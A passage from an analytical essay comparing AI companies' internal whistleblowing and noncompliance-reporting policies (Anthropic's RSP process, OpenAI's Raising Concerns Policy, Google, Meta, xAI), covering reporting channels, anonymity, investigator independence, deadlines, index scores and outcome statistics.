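The engineer may be wrong, because another team could have run the test and stored the result somewhere she can't see. Even if nobody ran it, she needs to identify a promise the company has broken, and version 3.4 of the RSP contains no simple rule that Anthropic must run a particular test before using a model internally. The closest is Anthropic's promise to keep to the safeguards that a Risk Report describes or else report noteworthy departures from them. The company could argue that it had complied if a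 manager recorded the omission and planned to disclose it, but the engineer has a much better case if nobody wrote anything down.

**She asks informally.** Most people would probably do this. In another online discussion, an Anthropic employee wrote that in practice they would post a noncompliance concern in whichever Slack channel seemed most suitable, and that this happened occasionally. Asking informally may also be the fastest way to solve the problem. A colleague might send her the missing result within minutes, or realise that nobody had run the test and stop the model that afternoon.

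But the colleague might also promise to look into it and then forget. Because the engineer hasn't made a report, Anthropic has no explicit duty to investigate or document her concern, and it doesn't have to appear in the quarterly update to the board. She may not realise this, because after telling a responsible person that a required test is missing, she could reasonably believe she has reported it. The simplest precaution would be for whoever receives an informal question to ask whether the person wants to make it a report.

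Asking informally can also keep her from staying anonymous later. If she asks about the test on Tuesday and an anonymous complaint about it arrives on Friday, her colleagues can easily guess who sent it.

**She sends an email.** This counts as a report, which Anthropic has promised to investigate promptly. If she gives her name, the investigator can ask which logs she checked and whether she knows who approved the model's use, which makes a technical question much easier to resolve.

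The report could still stall during triage. The Integrity and Compliance team has to recognise that a missing test result might be a breach of the RSP rather than an ordinary engineering problem. If the engineer mentions only the missing result, someone unfamiliar with the Risk Report might forward her message to the team that runs the tests. She can reduce this risk by quoting the relevant clause and explaining how the missing result contradicts it.

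The problem is harder if the RSO approved the model's use. Under the RSP, the RSO's duties include approving relevant deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments. The engineer may not know who approved this one, so she may not realize that her report concerns the RSO's conduct. The people who receive the report then have to notice the conflict and bring in someone else.

**She uses the hotline.** She can now report anonymously, which may be the only way she is willing to report. But her evidence could identify her, because perhaps only five people can see both the model's activity and the test results. If she leaves out the identifying details, the investigator may have too little information to substantiate her report, even though she is right, unless the two of them can keep exchanging messages through the hotline.

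If the investigator confirms that nobody ran the test, Anthropic might suspend internal use of the model until the test is done and change its software so that staff can't start a new model without a recorded result. The board would learn of the case in the next quarterly update.

Whether it would hear sooner depends on what counts as a "material safety risk". If the model passes the test a week late, an executive could say that the risk was never material. One could also argue that a week of unsupervised work by an untested model was a material risk whatever the test later showed. The RSP does not settle this. The public might read about the omission in the next Risk Report, but somebody at Anthropic would again have to decide that it was noteworthy.

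### The officer who judges complaints

The RSO carries out and interprets the RSP, and also receives reports that the company has broken it. In the engineer's case, the same person could have approved the model for use and then decided whether releasing it without the test was a breach.

Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, who have both served as RSO, also had senior roles in developing the models whose risks they were supposed to keep in check. McCandlish, a co-founder, was chief technology officer. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's October 2024 announcement, named Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, as his successor.

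There is a reasonable argument for this arrangement. Deciding whether a substitute test was good enough, or whether a missing safeguard mattered, takes technical knowledge that a compliance lawyer may lack. A senior scientist can also get a model switched off, whereas a junior official might only be able to raise the problem in a memo. Since February 2026, the triage team, the alternative recipients and the quarterly updates have made it harder for an RSO to suppress a complaint.

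These checks are weakest when a complaint is about a decision by the company's top leaders. The chief executive and the RSO jointly approve each Risk Report and any plans that follow from it, so a complaint about one of these decisions may concern both of them. An executive who doesn't report to the RSO may well report to the chief executive. The RSP provides for a board member to receive reports about the RSO's conduct but not about the chief executive's, and it does not require that board member to be independent of management.

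The noncompliance policy doesn't quite match the RSP here either. It sends a report about the RSO to "another senior leader", while the RSP requires at least one recipient to sit on the board. A senior leader who is also a director would meet both requirements. Otherwise, Anthropic would have to also send the report to a director or breach the RSP. The company could easily fix this by naming an independent director in the policy.

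### What falls outside the policy

The policy covers only the RSP. AIWI stressed that it is not a complete whistleblowing policy, because other misconduct and violations of the law are covered by separate policies, which were not public at the time. In its *Voluntary commitments*, Anthropic also lists a "Whistleblowing and Anti-retaliation Policy" for employees. AIWI found the relationship between the policies confusing and wanted to clarify it with the company before giving a fuller assessment.

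A narrow policy keeps reports about bioweapon safeguards separate from reports of expenses fraud and lets people who know the RSP handle them. But the reporter has to work out which policy applies, and many concerns don't fit neatly into one. If a manager hid a bad test result from a customer, for example, this could be noncompliance with the RSP, a breach of contract and possibly fraud. The choice is harder still because Anthropic uses separate documents for legal requirements that exceed or differ from what the RSP covers, including some in SB 53. A single entry point for all reports would avoid most of these problems, as long as the triage team did the sorting instead of the reporter.

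Staff have also lost a promised route for raising concerns about risk that involve no breach. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic committed to setting up ways for staff to raise any issue related to the policy, including the overall level of risk from its models. The governance section of version 3.0 has no equivalent. Staff can still comment on a draft Risk Report, and their feedback goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That may be a better route than a hotline for an argument about risk, but it is available only when there is a draft to comment on, and months can pass between reports.

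### No deadlines

Anthropic promises to investigate promptly but sets no deadline for acknowledging a report, finishing triage or reaching a conclusion. The engineer could hear nothing for a month and not know whether her report was moving slowly or had been lost. The RSP also contains no promise to tell the person who filed a report how the investigation ended.

Some investigations require staff to search months of logs, so an investigator with a fixed two-week deadline may close a difficult case too early. Anthropic's old three-month cycle for testing models caused a similar problem.

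This is a good objection to a deadline for the final answer, but not to a deadline for the first reply. Anthropic asks outside experts to comment publicly on a Risk Report within 30 days of receiving it, even though these reports are long and technical. It could surely tell an employee within a week or two whether it has accepted their report and who is investigating it.

The quarterly update is a limited backstop, since the board should still learn of a report that no one has acted on. But if the engineer files hers the day after an update, the directors may not hear of it for almost three months, and the model could be writing code all that time.

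### Protection for the reporter

In a section on "protected activity", Anthropic treats raising concerns internally about noncompliance with the RSP as legally protected from retaliation. AIWI could not tell which law this referred to and noted that the statement could have various legal bases. A company can promise not to punish people who report and can discipline managers who retaliate, but it can't create legal protection by declaring that it exists.

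The distinction could matter a great deal to someone who has lost their job. A statute that protects their report gives them a basis for a claim, but if only the company's policy protects it, they may have to persuade a court that the policy was a binding promise. Whistleblower laws usually protect reports of illegal conduct or serious danger to the public, and a breach of a voluntary policy may be neither. For example, if Anthropic published a Risk Report two weeks late, an employee who complained might have little protection beyond the company's promise.

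The statement could still help employees. A company that has told its staff their reports are legally protected would find it awkward to argue the opposite in court. The statement may also make managers more careful. But an employee might take it as legal advice and report something under their own name that they would otherwise have reported anonymously. Anthropic could remove most of this risk by naming the laws it means and saying which reports they cover.

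Employees who suffer retaliation are supposed to tell a manager or the People team, Anthropic's human resources department. This is common practice, and a good manager may be able to stop the retaliation quickly. But retaliation often comes from a manager, and an employee who reported anonymously would have to reveal that they made the report to complain about retaliation.

AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission to show why internal reporters need protection. In 2021, about 75% of the people behind successful whistleblower cases had first reported inside their company. Internal reporters made up 95% of the retaliation cases that the commission documented. The second figure suggests that a company's handling of retaliation matters at least as much as its hotline. It does not prove that reporting internally is more dangerous, because most people report internally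 first, and an employer can hardly punish someone for a report to a regulator that it doesn't know about.

Anthropic promises in the RSP that it "will protect reporters from retaliation", so retaliating against a reporter is itself noncompliance with the RSP. In an online debate about version 3.0, one defender of the new policy gave retaliation as an example of a serious violation, alongside knowingly misleading statements in a Risk Report. On that reading, an employee punished for reporting could bypass their manager by filing a second report by email or hotline, and the board would hear about it in the next quarterly update. Anthropic should say so in the policy, because an employee who has just been demoted is unlikely to work this out by comparing two documents.

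### Evidence that people use it

These steps don't show whether employees trust the process. In the December version, Anthropic committed to "measure and verify compliance" with the noncompliance policy through monitoring and internal and external reviews. AIWI called this a first for a frontier AI company, though it had no details of what Anthropic would measure. It suggested tracking the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, how often people who report suffer retaliation and how satisfied they are with the process.

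A year without reports could mean that Anthropic had kept its commitments, that staff had raised problems on Slack instead, or that they were afraid to report them. A high share of anonymous reports would be a worse sign, because it would suggest that people expected trouble if they gave their names. Even so, a few years of figures would help answer the question from the forum, where the employee asked outsiders to care about practice but could offer little evidence beyond personal experience.

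Anthropic has shared some of this information before, according to AIWI, when it informally told METR about use of the reporting system as part of a review of the RSP. Anthropic could make this regular by including the handling of noncompliance reports in the yearly outside review of the RSP's main procedural commitments. The reviewer could then check how long each report in a sample took and whether the board heard about it, and publish the totals without identifying anyone.

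## What other AI companies offer their staff

Of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Google, Meta and xAI have policies too, but outsiders know them mainly from codes of conduct and the companies' answers to the institute's survey.

### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI first published its policy in October 2024, a few months after a public dispute over its exit agreements. In the original three-page version, OpenAI (2024) promised to investigate misconduct but referred complaints about launches, research plans and other business decisions to the teams responsible for them. An employee who thought a launch was unsafe could therefore end up complaining to the people in charge of it.

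OpenAI replaced its earlier policy with a 13-page version on 12 January 2026. The new version covers interns, contractors and "anyone else providing services" to the company (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's policy, by contrast, leaves contractors unsure whether they can use it. However, OpenAI asks contractors to tell their own employer first, unless the concern involves OpenAI's employees or is an emergency.

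OpenAI staff can report misconduct to their manager, HR, Legal, Compliance or the security investigators. The company prefers that they raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions about research and launches, because these concerns need a lot of context, but staff can go to Compliance at any time. They can also report either kind of concern through the Integrity Line, a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. Compliance can use it to ask the reporter questions without learning who they are.

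### A breach that may not get an investigation

OpenAI's list of AI safety concerns begins with "Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework", so staff can clearly report a breach of the framework, but they can't count on an investigation.

When someone reports a safety concern at OpenAI, Compliance discusses it with experts on the subject. It can then pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or take it no further if it concludes that the right people are already dealing with the decision. OpenAI states that this process is "not considered a formal investigation", because its purpose is to help the company make good decisions.

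OpenAI has a more demanding procedure for reports of misconduct. It aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and checks for conflicts of interest. It gives any credible allegation to an investigation team, which collects documents and interviews people. The reporter should get an update within 30 days, barring exceptional circumstances. In some cases, including those about retaliation, OpenAI may also check in with the reporter 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

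These deadlines appear only in the part of the policy on misconduct. For safety concerns, OpenAI promises to tell the reporter once the review has ended, but sets no deadline for ending it. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) praises the deadlines as one of three major improvements and does not mention this limit.

A breach of the Preparedness Framework can also be misconduct, but OpenAI's definition of misconduct covers violations of the law and only "intentional violations" of its AI safety policies. Suppose the engineer who couldn't find a test result worked at OpenAI. If a manager had skipped the test to meet a launch date, her report should lead to an investigation. If somebody had forgotten to run it, she might get only a review. She probably wouldn't know which had happened, and an investigation is largely meant to find that out.

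The 2024 version listed violations of company policies on AI safety as an example of what staff could report, without requiring that they be intentional. The new version is better in most ways, but narrower on this point.

California law requires OpenAI to follow its published framework, so an accidental breach of the framework could still be misconduct if it also broke that law. An employee's report would be stronger if she said explicitly that the breach broke the law.

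Anthropic promises to investigate any formal report of noncompliance but sets no deadlines. OpenAI does set deadlines, though it doesn't promise to investigate every breach of its framework. Each company could fix its policy by adding the relevant paragraph from the other's.

### OpenAI's protections for reporters

OpenAI protects anyone who reasonably believes that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. Its definition of retaliation includes subtle treatment, such as repeatedly isolating someone. Staff can go to an outside authority without telling the company first, and OpenAI points them to the California Attorney General's hotline for reports that it has broken the state's AI law.

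In 2024 OpenAI prohibited staff from trying to find out who had made an anonymous report, but its current policy has no such rule. OpenAI now says it cannot use the hotline's metadata to identify anyone. That technical safeguard is useful, but it wouldn't stop a manager from asking around to find out who had seen a particular document.

AIWI, which had sent OpenAI comments on the 2024 version, judged that the new version significantly or partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. It called the policy the most comprehensive at any leading AI company. It also found that the policy has no right of appeal, no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders and no explanation of how independent Compliance is from Legal and management. OpenAI may notify the board's Audit Committee of serious misconduct, but the policy does not name a director staff can report to.

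### Google, Meta and xAI

Google publishes a code of conduct that lists reporting channels for employees and contractors and forbids retaliation. Its detailed policies are internal, but in late 2025 Google said in the Future of Life Institute's survey that they covered breaches of its safety framework, allowed anonymous reports and let staff go to a board member or an independent outside party.

Google also ticked the strongest option on deadlines, which meant acknowledging a report within seven days, giving updates within 30 and reaching an outcome within 90. If the company missed a deadline, the reporter could escalate internally or to a regulator. As described, these terms are better than what Anthropic or OpenAI has published, but nobody outside Google can check the wording for exceptions like the ones in OpenAI's policy.

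Meta's general reporting channels are easier to see. *Keep Building Better*, its code of conduct, directs staff to managers, Legal, Compliance, HR, Internal Audit or an anonymous line called SpeakUp. It refers them to a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy for more detail, but Meta shares that policy only with its own personnel.

Meta was still developing a separate process for reporting breaches of its safety framework when it published the framework's second version. According to Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, employees will be able to report noncompliance anonymously and get regular updates. All reports will ultimately go to an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk.

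The two executives are an awkward choice to receive these reports because they decide which risk category a model belongs in, and either can approve its release. An employee who thought they had put a dangerous model in too low a category would, in effect, have to complain to them about their own decision. Anthropic has a similar problem with its Responsible Scaling Officer, but it offers other recipients, while Meta's framework mentions no others for these reports.

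xAI has disclosed little, and what it has disclosed is weak. It told the institute in late 2025 that its policy covered violations of the law, but it did not tick the box for breaches of its safety framework. Staff could report anonymously, though xAI specified no technical measures to protect their identity. They could go to a manager, Legal, HR or a public authority. xAI set no deadlines and listed no specific forms of retaliation that it prohibited. It did not answer the 2026 survey, so these answers may be out of date.

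### Microsoft, Mistral and the Chinese developers

The institute cites Microsoft, which it does not grade, as an example of a large company that is open about its whistleblowing system and publishes annual statistics on it. Such statistics can show that people use a system, but readers can learn little from them about AI safety unless the company counts safety reports separately from complaints about expenses or harassment.

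Mistral says it has a formal whistleblower policy, which it has not published, and an anonymous channel for "users" to report problems or suspected fraud. Alibaba's code of ethics tells employees to report violations to a compliance officer and forbids retaliation. The institute found no public policy at DeepSeek or Z.ai, and Z.ai skipped the survey's whistleblowing questions. These companies may have internal channels that outsiders don't know about. But none of the four has published a safety framework, so their staff have no published framework to report breaches of.

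| Company | Public policy | Framework breaches named | Anonymous channel | Alternative recipient | Outcome statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for the RSP | Yes | Yes | An executive who does not report to the RSO | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, as a safety concern | Yes | HR, Legal and others for misconduct; only Compliance for escalating safety concerns | No |
| Google DeepMind | Code of conduct only | Yes, according to Google | Yes, according to Google | Board member or outside party, according to Google | No |
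| Meta | Code of conduct only | In a planned protocol | Yes | Several for general complaints; none named for framework breaches | No |
| xAI | No | No | Yes, without stated technical protection | Manager, Legal or HR | No |
| Microsoft | Open about its system | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Yes, for reports in general |
| Mistral | No | No framework | Yes, described as for users | None known | No |
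| Alibaba Cloud | Code of ethics only | No framework | None found | None named | No |
| DeepSeek and Z.ai | No | No framework | None found | None found | No |

### How a private policy can score well

The Future of Life Institute scores these policies as part of its AI Safety Index. It rates 29 items from 0 to 10 in five groups: reporting channels, protection from retaliation, investigations, management of the system, and provisions specific to AI. It drew most of the items from international standards and the European Union's whistleblowing directive. A company gets 0 on any item for which the institute has no information.

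The Future of Life Institute released its late-2025 edition on 2 December, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). The scores in that edition are the institute's own. The next edition followed in July 2026.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 |
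| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Even the leading companies score well below 10, though 10 is a very high bar. The Future of Life Institute gave ISO 37002, the international standard for whistleblowing systems, 8.35 on an earlier version of the scale (*Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis*, 2025).

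Google came first in December with a policy that the public could not read. This was possible because the institute counts survey answers as evidence, and because secrecy costs very little on this scale. Access to the policy is one of eight items in one of the five groups. Google got 2 for it and OpenAI got 10, but since the overall score is roughly the average of the five groups, the difference was worth only 0.2 points. (The index has a separate indicator for how much a company publishes.)

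The survey matters far more. Google's score was 1.54 in July 2025 and more than tripled by December, after the company disclosed more about its policy. Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, cited this openness as an example of progress. Meta did not answer the late-2025 survey but answered the next one, and its score more than doubled. So a rising score may mean that a company has improved its policy, or just that it has described it.

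Answering a survey is better than saying nothing, but the institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' answers. A company may even benefit from keeping its policy private, because outsiders can't see any exceptions in it. Anyone can read in OpenAI's policy that a report about the Preparedness Framework may not lead to a formal investigation. If Google's policy has a similar exception, a ticked box in a survey would not reveal it.

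### Small differences in the scores

The order of the top three companies means very little, because several of the marks are hard to explain. In July 2026 OpenAI scored 0 on whether investigators can exchange messages with anonymous reporters, although its policy describes such exchanges. Full marks on that question would have raised its overall score to about 5.6, level with Google's.

Google got 0 for acknowledging reports within seven days and 2 for giving feedback within three months, although it told the institute that it did both. With full marks for both, it would have scored more than 6 and come first. The institute may have wanted stronger evidence than a survey answer, but it accepted survey answers elsewhere.

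Google also reported no changes to its policy between the two editions, yet its score rose by 0.7. Its mark for confidentiality rose from 2 to 8, while its mark for anonymous two-way reporting fell from 10 to 0. Meta got 10 for protecting people who report breaches of its safety framework, even though it was still developing the process for those reports.

The larger gaps are more informative, because it would take many mistakes to produce a gap like the one between xAI (1.0) and Anthropic (5.7). Some of that gap reflects how much each company disclosed.

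Even an accurate score would describe only the written policy, not whether staff trust the channel, whether investigators find the truth or what happens to people who report. The institute looks at companies' track records separately, and warns that Meta's reasonable policy score is "undermined by active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement". Karl Koch, who co-leads AIWI, similarly presents OpenAI's recent dismissals as evidence of the dangers of self-policing in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026).

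The index's overall governance grades cover track records and company structure as well as policies, and they show clearer differences between the companies. In July 2026 Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+.

### The campaign to publish policies

AIWI wants companies to let outsiders judge these systems for themselves. Its "Publish Your Policies" campaign, set out in AIWI's *AI Companies*, defines three levels of transparency:

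- **Level 0:** the company discloses that it has a policy, and perhaps gives a hotline number.
- **Level 1:** it publishes the policy, including who is protected, what they can report and how investigations work.
- **Level 2:** it also publishes evidence of how well the system works, such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, complaints of retaliation and how many reporters later left the company.

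AIWI asks every company to reach at least Level 1. Its table of companies places only OpenAI at Level 1 and no company at Level 2. The table does not reflect Anthropic's publication in December 2025.

AIWI points out that the levels measure openness rather than quality, so reaching Level 1 does not mean a company's policy is good. AIWI says such a policy should include, for example, a right of appeal, guarantees of independence and a clear statement that staff can enforce their rights. OpenAI reached Level 1 with a policy that AIWI criticised for lacking independent oversight and for leaving it unclear whether staff could enforce its protections.

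Many of the current and former staff and contractors AIWI interviewed did not know or understand their company's reporting system. One respondent to its anonymous survey said it felt "uncomfortable to inquire" about the rules directly. If the policy is public, employees can read it at home without anyone at work learning that they are interested. This seems to me the best argument for publication, and it applies even if no outsider reads the policy.

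Outside criticism can also improve a policy. OpenAI's revision addressed many of AIWI's comments at least in part, although the company said it had begun revising before it received them. AIWI also cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 US companies. Companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This finding supports having a reporting channel that employees use, but it doesn't show that publishing the policy makes them use it.

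Other industries show that publishing whistleblowing policies and case statistics is practical. ASML, Heineken and Tata Steel publish their policies, and a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54% published case statistics. AI companies could do the same without revealing anything about their models.

### Why companies keep policies private

Most companies with private policies have not said why they keep them private. Google and xAI gave no explanation when the survey asked for one, according to the Future of Life Institute. Meta replied in 2026 that its policy was available to all its personnel and summarised in its public code of conduct, but this does not explain why the full policy is private. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not respond when a journalist asked whether they would publish their policies.

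The companies' best-known worry is about trade secrets. According to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose such secrets. When it published its revised policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. Its confidentiality agreements still prohibit employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

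A company can reasonably worry that employees will disclose information useful to competitors, but that is a poor reason to hide its reporting policy. A competitor can't learn how to train a model from a list of hotlines and deadlines. The company might more plausibly fear that critics or a dismissed employee's lawyer would quote the policy against it, but publication is useful to staff for the same reason.

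Koch told Transformer that an AI company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign, even though AIWI had offered to help the company before and after the launch. He declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

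## What makes an internal reporting channel safe and effective

Before using a hotline, an employee needs to know who could learn her name and whether anyone competent will investigate her report. Both answers depend on practical details that a policy may barely mention.

### How an anonymous hotline works

Companies often pay an outside firm to run their hotline. The employee fills in a form on the firm's website or phones a call centre, where an operator types up what she says. She doesn't have to give her name. The firm gives her a case number and a password, and passes the report to the company. If the investigator has questions, he posts them to the case, and she answers them the next time she logs in. They can go on like this for months, but he can't reach her if she loses the password or stops checking.

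Before Anthropic published its policy, an employee described the company's internal reporting system in an online discussion. Anyone with the link could open the reporting site and upload documents, so staff could file a report from a home computer or after leaving the company. The employee had forgotten the name of the internal shortcut to the policy and found it by searching a list, then added a few alternative names so that others could find it more easily.

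When an outside firm runs the hotline, the company sees the report, any attachments and any later messages. It shouldn't see the reporter's phone number or IP address, which a good hotline firm withholds or never stores. Employees have to take this partly on trust, since the firm works for their employer. Attachments can also identify the reporter, because many files record who created them.

In survey answers from late 2025, collected in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all said they had technical measures to protect people who report anonymously. OpenAI and Anthropic also said they had confidentiality commitments for people who give their names, but Google chose an option that didn't include such commitments.

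Confidentiality may matter to more people than anonymity does, because few employees report through a hotline. The law firm Davis Polk (2012) summarised US surveys of employees who had reported misconduct. Most had first gone to their supervisor or higher management, and only 11% had contacted a hotline.

### Working out who sent a report

Even if a hotline hides an employee's name, the details in what she writes can identify her. Suppose an AI company is drafting a report on the risks of a new model, and a manager deletes a test result that makes the model look dangerous. An employee uses the hotline from home to report that the result was in the draft on Tuesday morning and gone by the afternoon, and that the manager told a meeting the result would only confuse the board.

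If the manager sees her report, he can narrow down the list of suspects:

| What the manager checks | People who could have sent the report | Chance of guessing right at random |
|---|---|---|
| Who has permission to open the draft | 40 | 2.5% |
| Who opened it on Tuesday morning, according to the access log | 12 | 8% |
| Which of those people were at the meeting | 3 | 33% |

If one of the three objected at the meeting, or asked on Slack where the result had gone, the manager will probably conclude that she made the report. He could be wrong, because the reporter might have heard about the meeting from a colleague, and he would then be blaming someone who hadn't reported anything.

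Every clue in this example came from the company's own records or the report itself, so the hotline was not at fault. Using a work laptop would have increased the risk, because the company's network might have logged a visit to the reporting site shortly before the report arrived. AIWI asks AI company staff to use a personal device and a private network when answering its survey about raising concerns.

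Even learning about a channel can alert an employee's manager. A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically found out if someone had taken part in training on internal whistleblowing, which would discourage the people who need the training from taking it.

When only one person could have made a report, the company can do slightly more than promise strongly not to retaliate, though the Anthropic employee thought it could do little else. The investigator can keep the text of the report from the accused manager and present the inquiry as a routine check of all recent drafts. The company can also restrict who may search access logs and can record each search, so that a manager who uses them to look for the reporter leaves a record.

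### How much detail to include

Investigators have good reason to want detailed reports. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays people for useful tips about financial wrongdoing. According to its *OWB 2021 Annual Report* (2022), SEC staff are more likely to pursue a tip that is specific, timely and supported by documents, and less likely to investigate blanket assertions. A report that only accuses an AI company of hiding bad test results, with no supporting detail, would protect its author well but achieve very little.

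The employee in the example could have protected herself better, without weakening her case much, by leaving out the remark at the meeting. It narrowed the possible reporters to three people, and the investigator didn't need it to confirm that the result had disappeared. She could instead have asked him to compare two versions of the draft, which all 40 people could open. Reporters can help protect themselves by saying where the evidence is without revealing how they learned of it. Sometimes this is impossible, for example when the only evidence is a conversation between two people.

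AI companies also have good reason to keep technical material out of reports stored on an outside firm's servers. A complaint about testing a model for biological weapons risks might contain dangerous information, and a complaint about security might describe a weakness that a thief could use. But if a company forbids technical material while asking for as much detail as possible, a cautious employee may leave out the log entry that proves her case, or include it and then worry that she has broken her confidentiality agreement.

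An employee can limit the sensitive information in a report by giving the name of a file or the number of a test run, which the investigator can look up inside the company. For anything more sensitive, the investigator can offer a secure internal route. The company should also promise not to discipline anyone who includes too much detail in good faith. Even a file name is a strong clue to who made an anonymous report if only four people know that the file exists.

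The investigator may then need an expert to explain what the file means, and the best expert could easily be on the reporter's team. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its investigators can consult internal AI experts and keep the details of a case confidential where necessary. This works less well when few people at the company understand the subject. If only six do, asking one of them about an unusual test may reveal what the case is about.

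### Who should investigate

The international standard ISO 37002 divides the handling of a report into four steps: receiving it, assessing it, addressing it and concluding the case. Under the standard, organisations should be impartial throughout. This is difficult inside a company because almost every employee ultimately answers to the same few people.

At a minimum, the person accused shouldn't receive the report, choose the investigator or decide the outcome. Someone who sees a complaint about themselves can try to identify the reporter and alter records before anyone examines them. Giving the case to a subordinate of the accused doesn't solve this, since the subordinate would be investigating the person who sets their pay.

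Participants in the online discussion about Anthropic raised a version of this problem. At the time, staff who didn't trust the Responsible Scaling Officer could escalate a report to the board. Their contact there was Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. An employee could feel awkward complaining to her about her brother, even without suspecting her of anything. A commenter wanted the option of reporting to a director who was neither of them. The Anthropic employee said they would be comfortable raising a concern with either, but offered to suggest adding another board member.

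On paper, AI companies' investigators are very independent. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all told the Future of Life Institute in late 2025 that their investigators could open a case against senior management and bring in outside experts without approval.

The survey answers should be read with some caution. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (July 2025), xAI said that investigators needed management's approval to start and that staff could not report anonymously. Both answers had improved by November. But in July xAI also listed five forms of retaliation that its policy prohibited, and in November it listed none. xAI may have rewritten its policy in between, or a different person may have filled in the form.

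OpenAI's answers aren't fully consistent either. It said its investigators could hire outside experts without approval, but it didn't tick the box for having a budget to do so. An investigator who has to ask management for the money isn't fully independent of management.

### Deadlines and the board

An acknowledgement confirms to the reporter that her message has arrived and that a named person or team is now responsible for it. If a manager later claims that nobody raised the problem, the company's own records will show that someone did. A deadline also lets an anonymous reporter know roughly when to log in and check for questions.

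A deadline for feedback helps an employee who has reported a concern decide what to do next. Suppose she reported a missing test result. If the investigator tells her after a month that he found it, she can stop worrying. If he hasn't started, she can go to a director or a regulator. California's SB 53 requires monthly updates for some people who make reports.

Companies also have a selfish reason to answer internal reports. In the surveys that Davis Polk described, 17% of the employees made a second report outside their company, generally because they were disappointed with the response to the first. The largest whistleblower award the SEC had made to a single person by 2021, about $114 million, went to someone who had repeatedly raised the problem internally before going to the authorities.

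Deadlines are also easy to add. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in November 2025 that it had no deadlines for acknowledging, updating or resolving reports. Two months later it published a policy that set some deadlines for misconduct cases.

A regular summary to the board is enough for most complaints, because directors can't usefully supervise each one as it comes in. But if a report accuses the chief executive, the investigator needs to go to the board straight away, because nobody else can overrule the accused. The same applies if serious harm could happen before the next board meeting, for instance because the company is about to release a model without a safeguard it promised. The investigator should also go straight to the board if they have confirmed a breach and management won't fix it, since otherwise the company can simply ignore the investigation's findings.

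The director who receives such a case should be independent of management and able to hire a lawyer or technical expert without the chief executive's permission.

### Outcome statistics

A company's policy describes how it should handle reports, but outsiders need figures on past reports to see how it usually handles them, and each figure is easy to misread.

| Figure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
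|---|---|---|
| Reports received | Whether staff use the channel | A low number may mean few problems or a lot of fear |
| Share anonymous | Whether staff trust the company with their names | The company may simply advertise its anonymous line more than its other channels |
| Share substantiated | Whether investigators ever find that a reporter was right | Rejecting weak reports at the start makes the share look higher |
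| Retaliation complaints | Whether people get into trouble for reporting | People who have suffered retaliation may be afraid to complain again |
| Time to close a case | Whether reports get stuck | Investigators can close cases quickly by doing little work |

The figures are more useful together. Two hypothetical AI companies have 2,000 employees each and identical policies. Last year, the first received two reports, both anonymous, and substantiated neither. The second received 30, ten of them anonymous, and substantiated 12. It also received one complaint of retaliation, which it upheld. Most people with a concern would be better off working at the second company, even though a newspaper could make it look much worse.

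Large samples from other industries provide a rough comparison. The 134 companies that responded to a survey of whistleblowing systems by the Australian regulator ASIC (2025) had received 8,095 disclosures in a year, or about 60 each. Corporate Compliance Insights cites a benchmark from the hotline firm NAVEX, covering more than two million reports at over 4,000 organisations, in which about half the reports were anonymous. Corporate Compliance Insights attributes this largely to fear of retaliation. If nine in ten reports at an AI company were anonymous, that could be a sign that fear of retaliation is unusually common there, though a company with only a handful of reports could reach that share by chance.

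AI companies have published almost nothing about how well their internal reporting channels work. In its late-2025 assessment, the Future of Life Institute gave all eight companies 0 for regularly measuring outcomes, such as how long investigations take and how many reporters suffer retaliation. All eight also got 0 for training staff to use the reporting system and for having an outside auditor certify it. The institute gives a 0 when it has no information, so some companies may be collecting figures privately.

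Anthropic has not published any figures on how staff use its channel. The company informally shared information with METR, but AIWI gives no numbers from it, so the public can't tell how many reports, if any, Anthropic has received.

The one decent argument against publishing report totals is that staff may be able to guess who made a report, for example if the company received only three in a year and substantiated one. The company could avoid this by publishing combined totals for several years.

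The argument that published statistics could identify whistleblowers is much weaker when the numbers are larger. *Going Dark(er)* (Platt, 2023) criticises the SEC for leaving six kinds of statistics out of its 2022 report on whistleblowers, including the share of insiders who had first reported internally. The SEC has a legal duty to protect whistleblowers' identities, but Platt, a law professor, couldn't see how anyone would identify a person from totals like these.

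### Hotline use and later lawsuits

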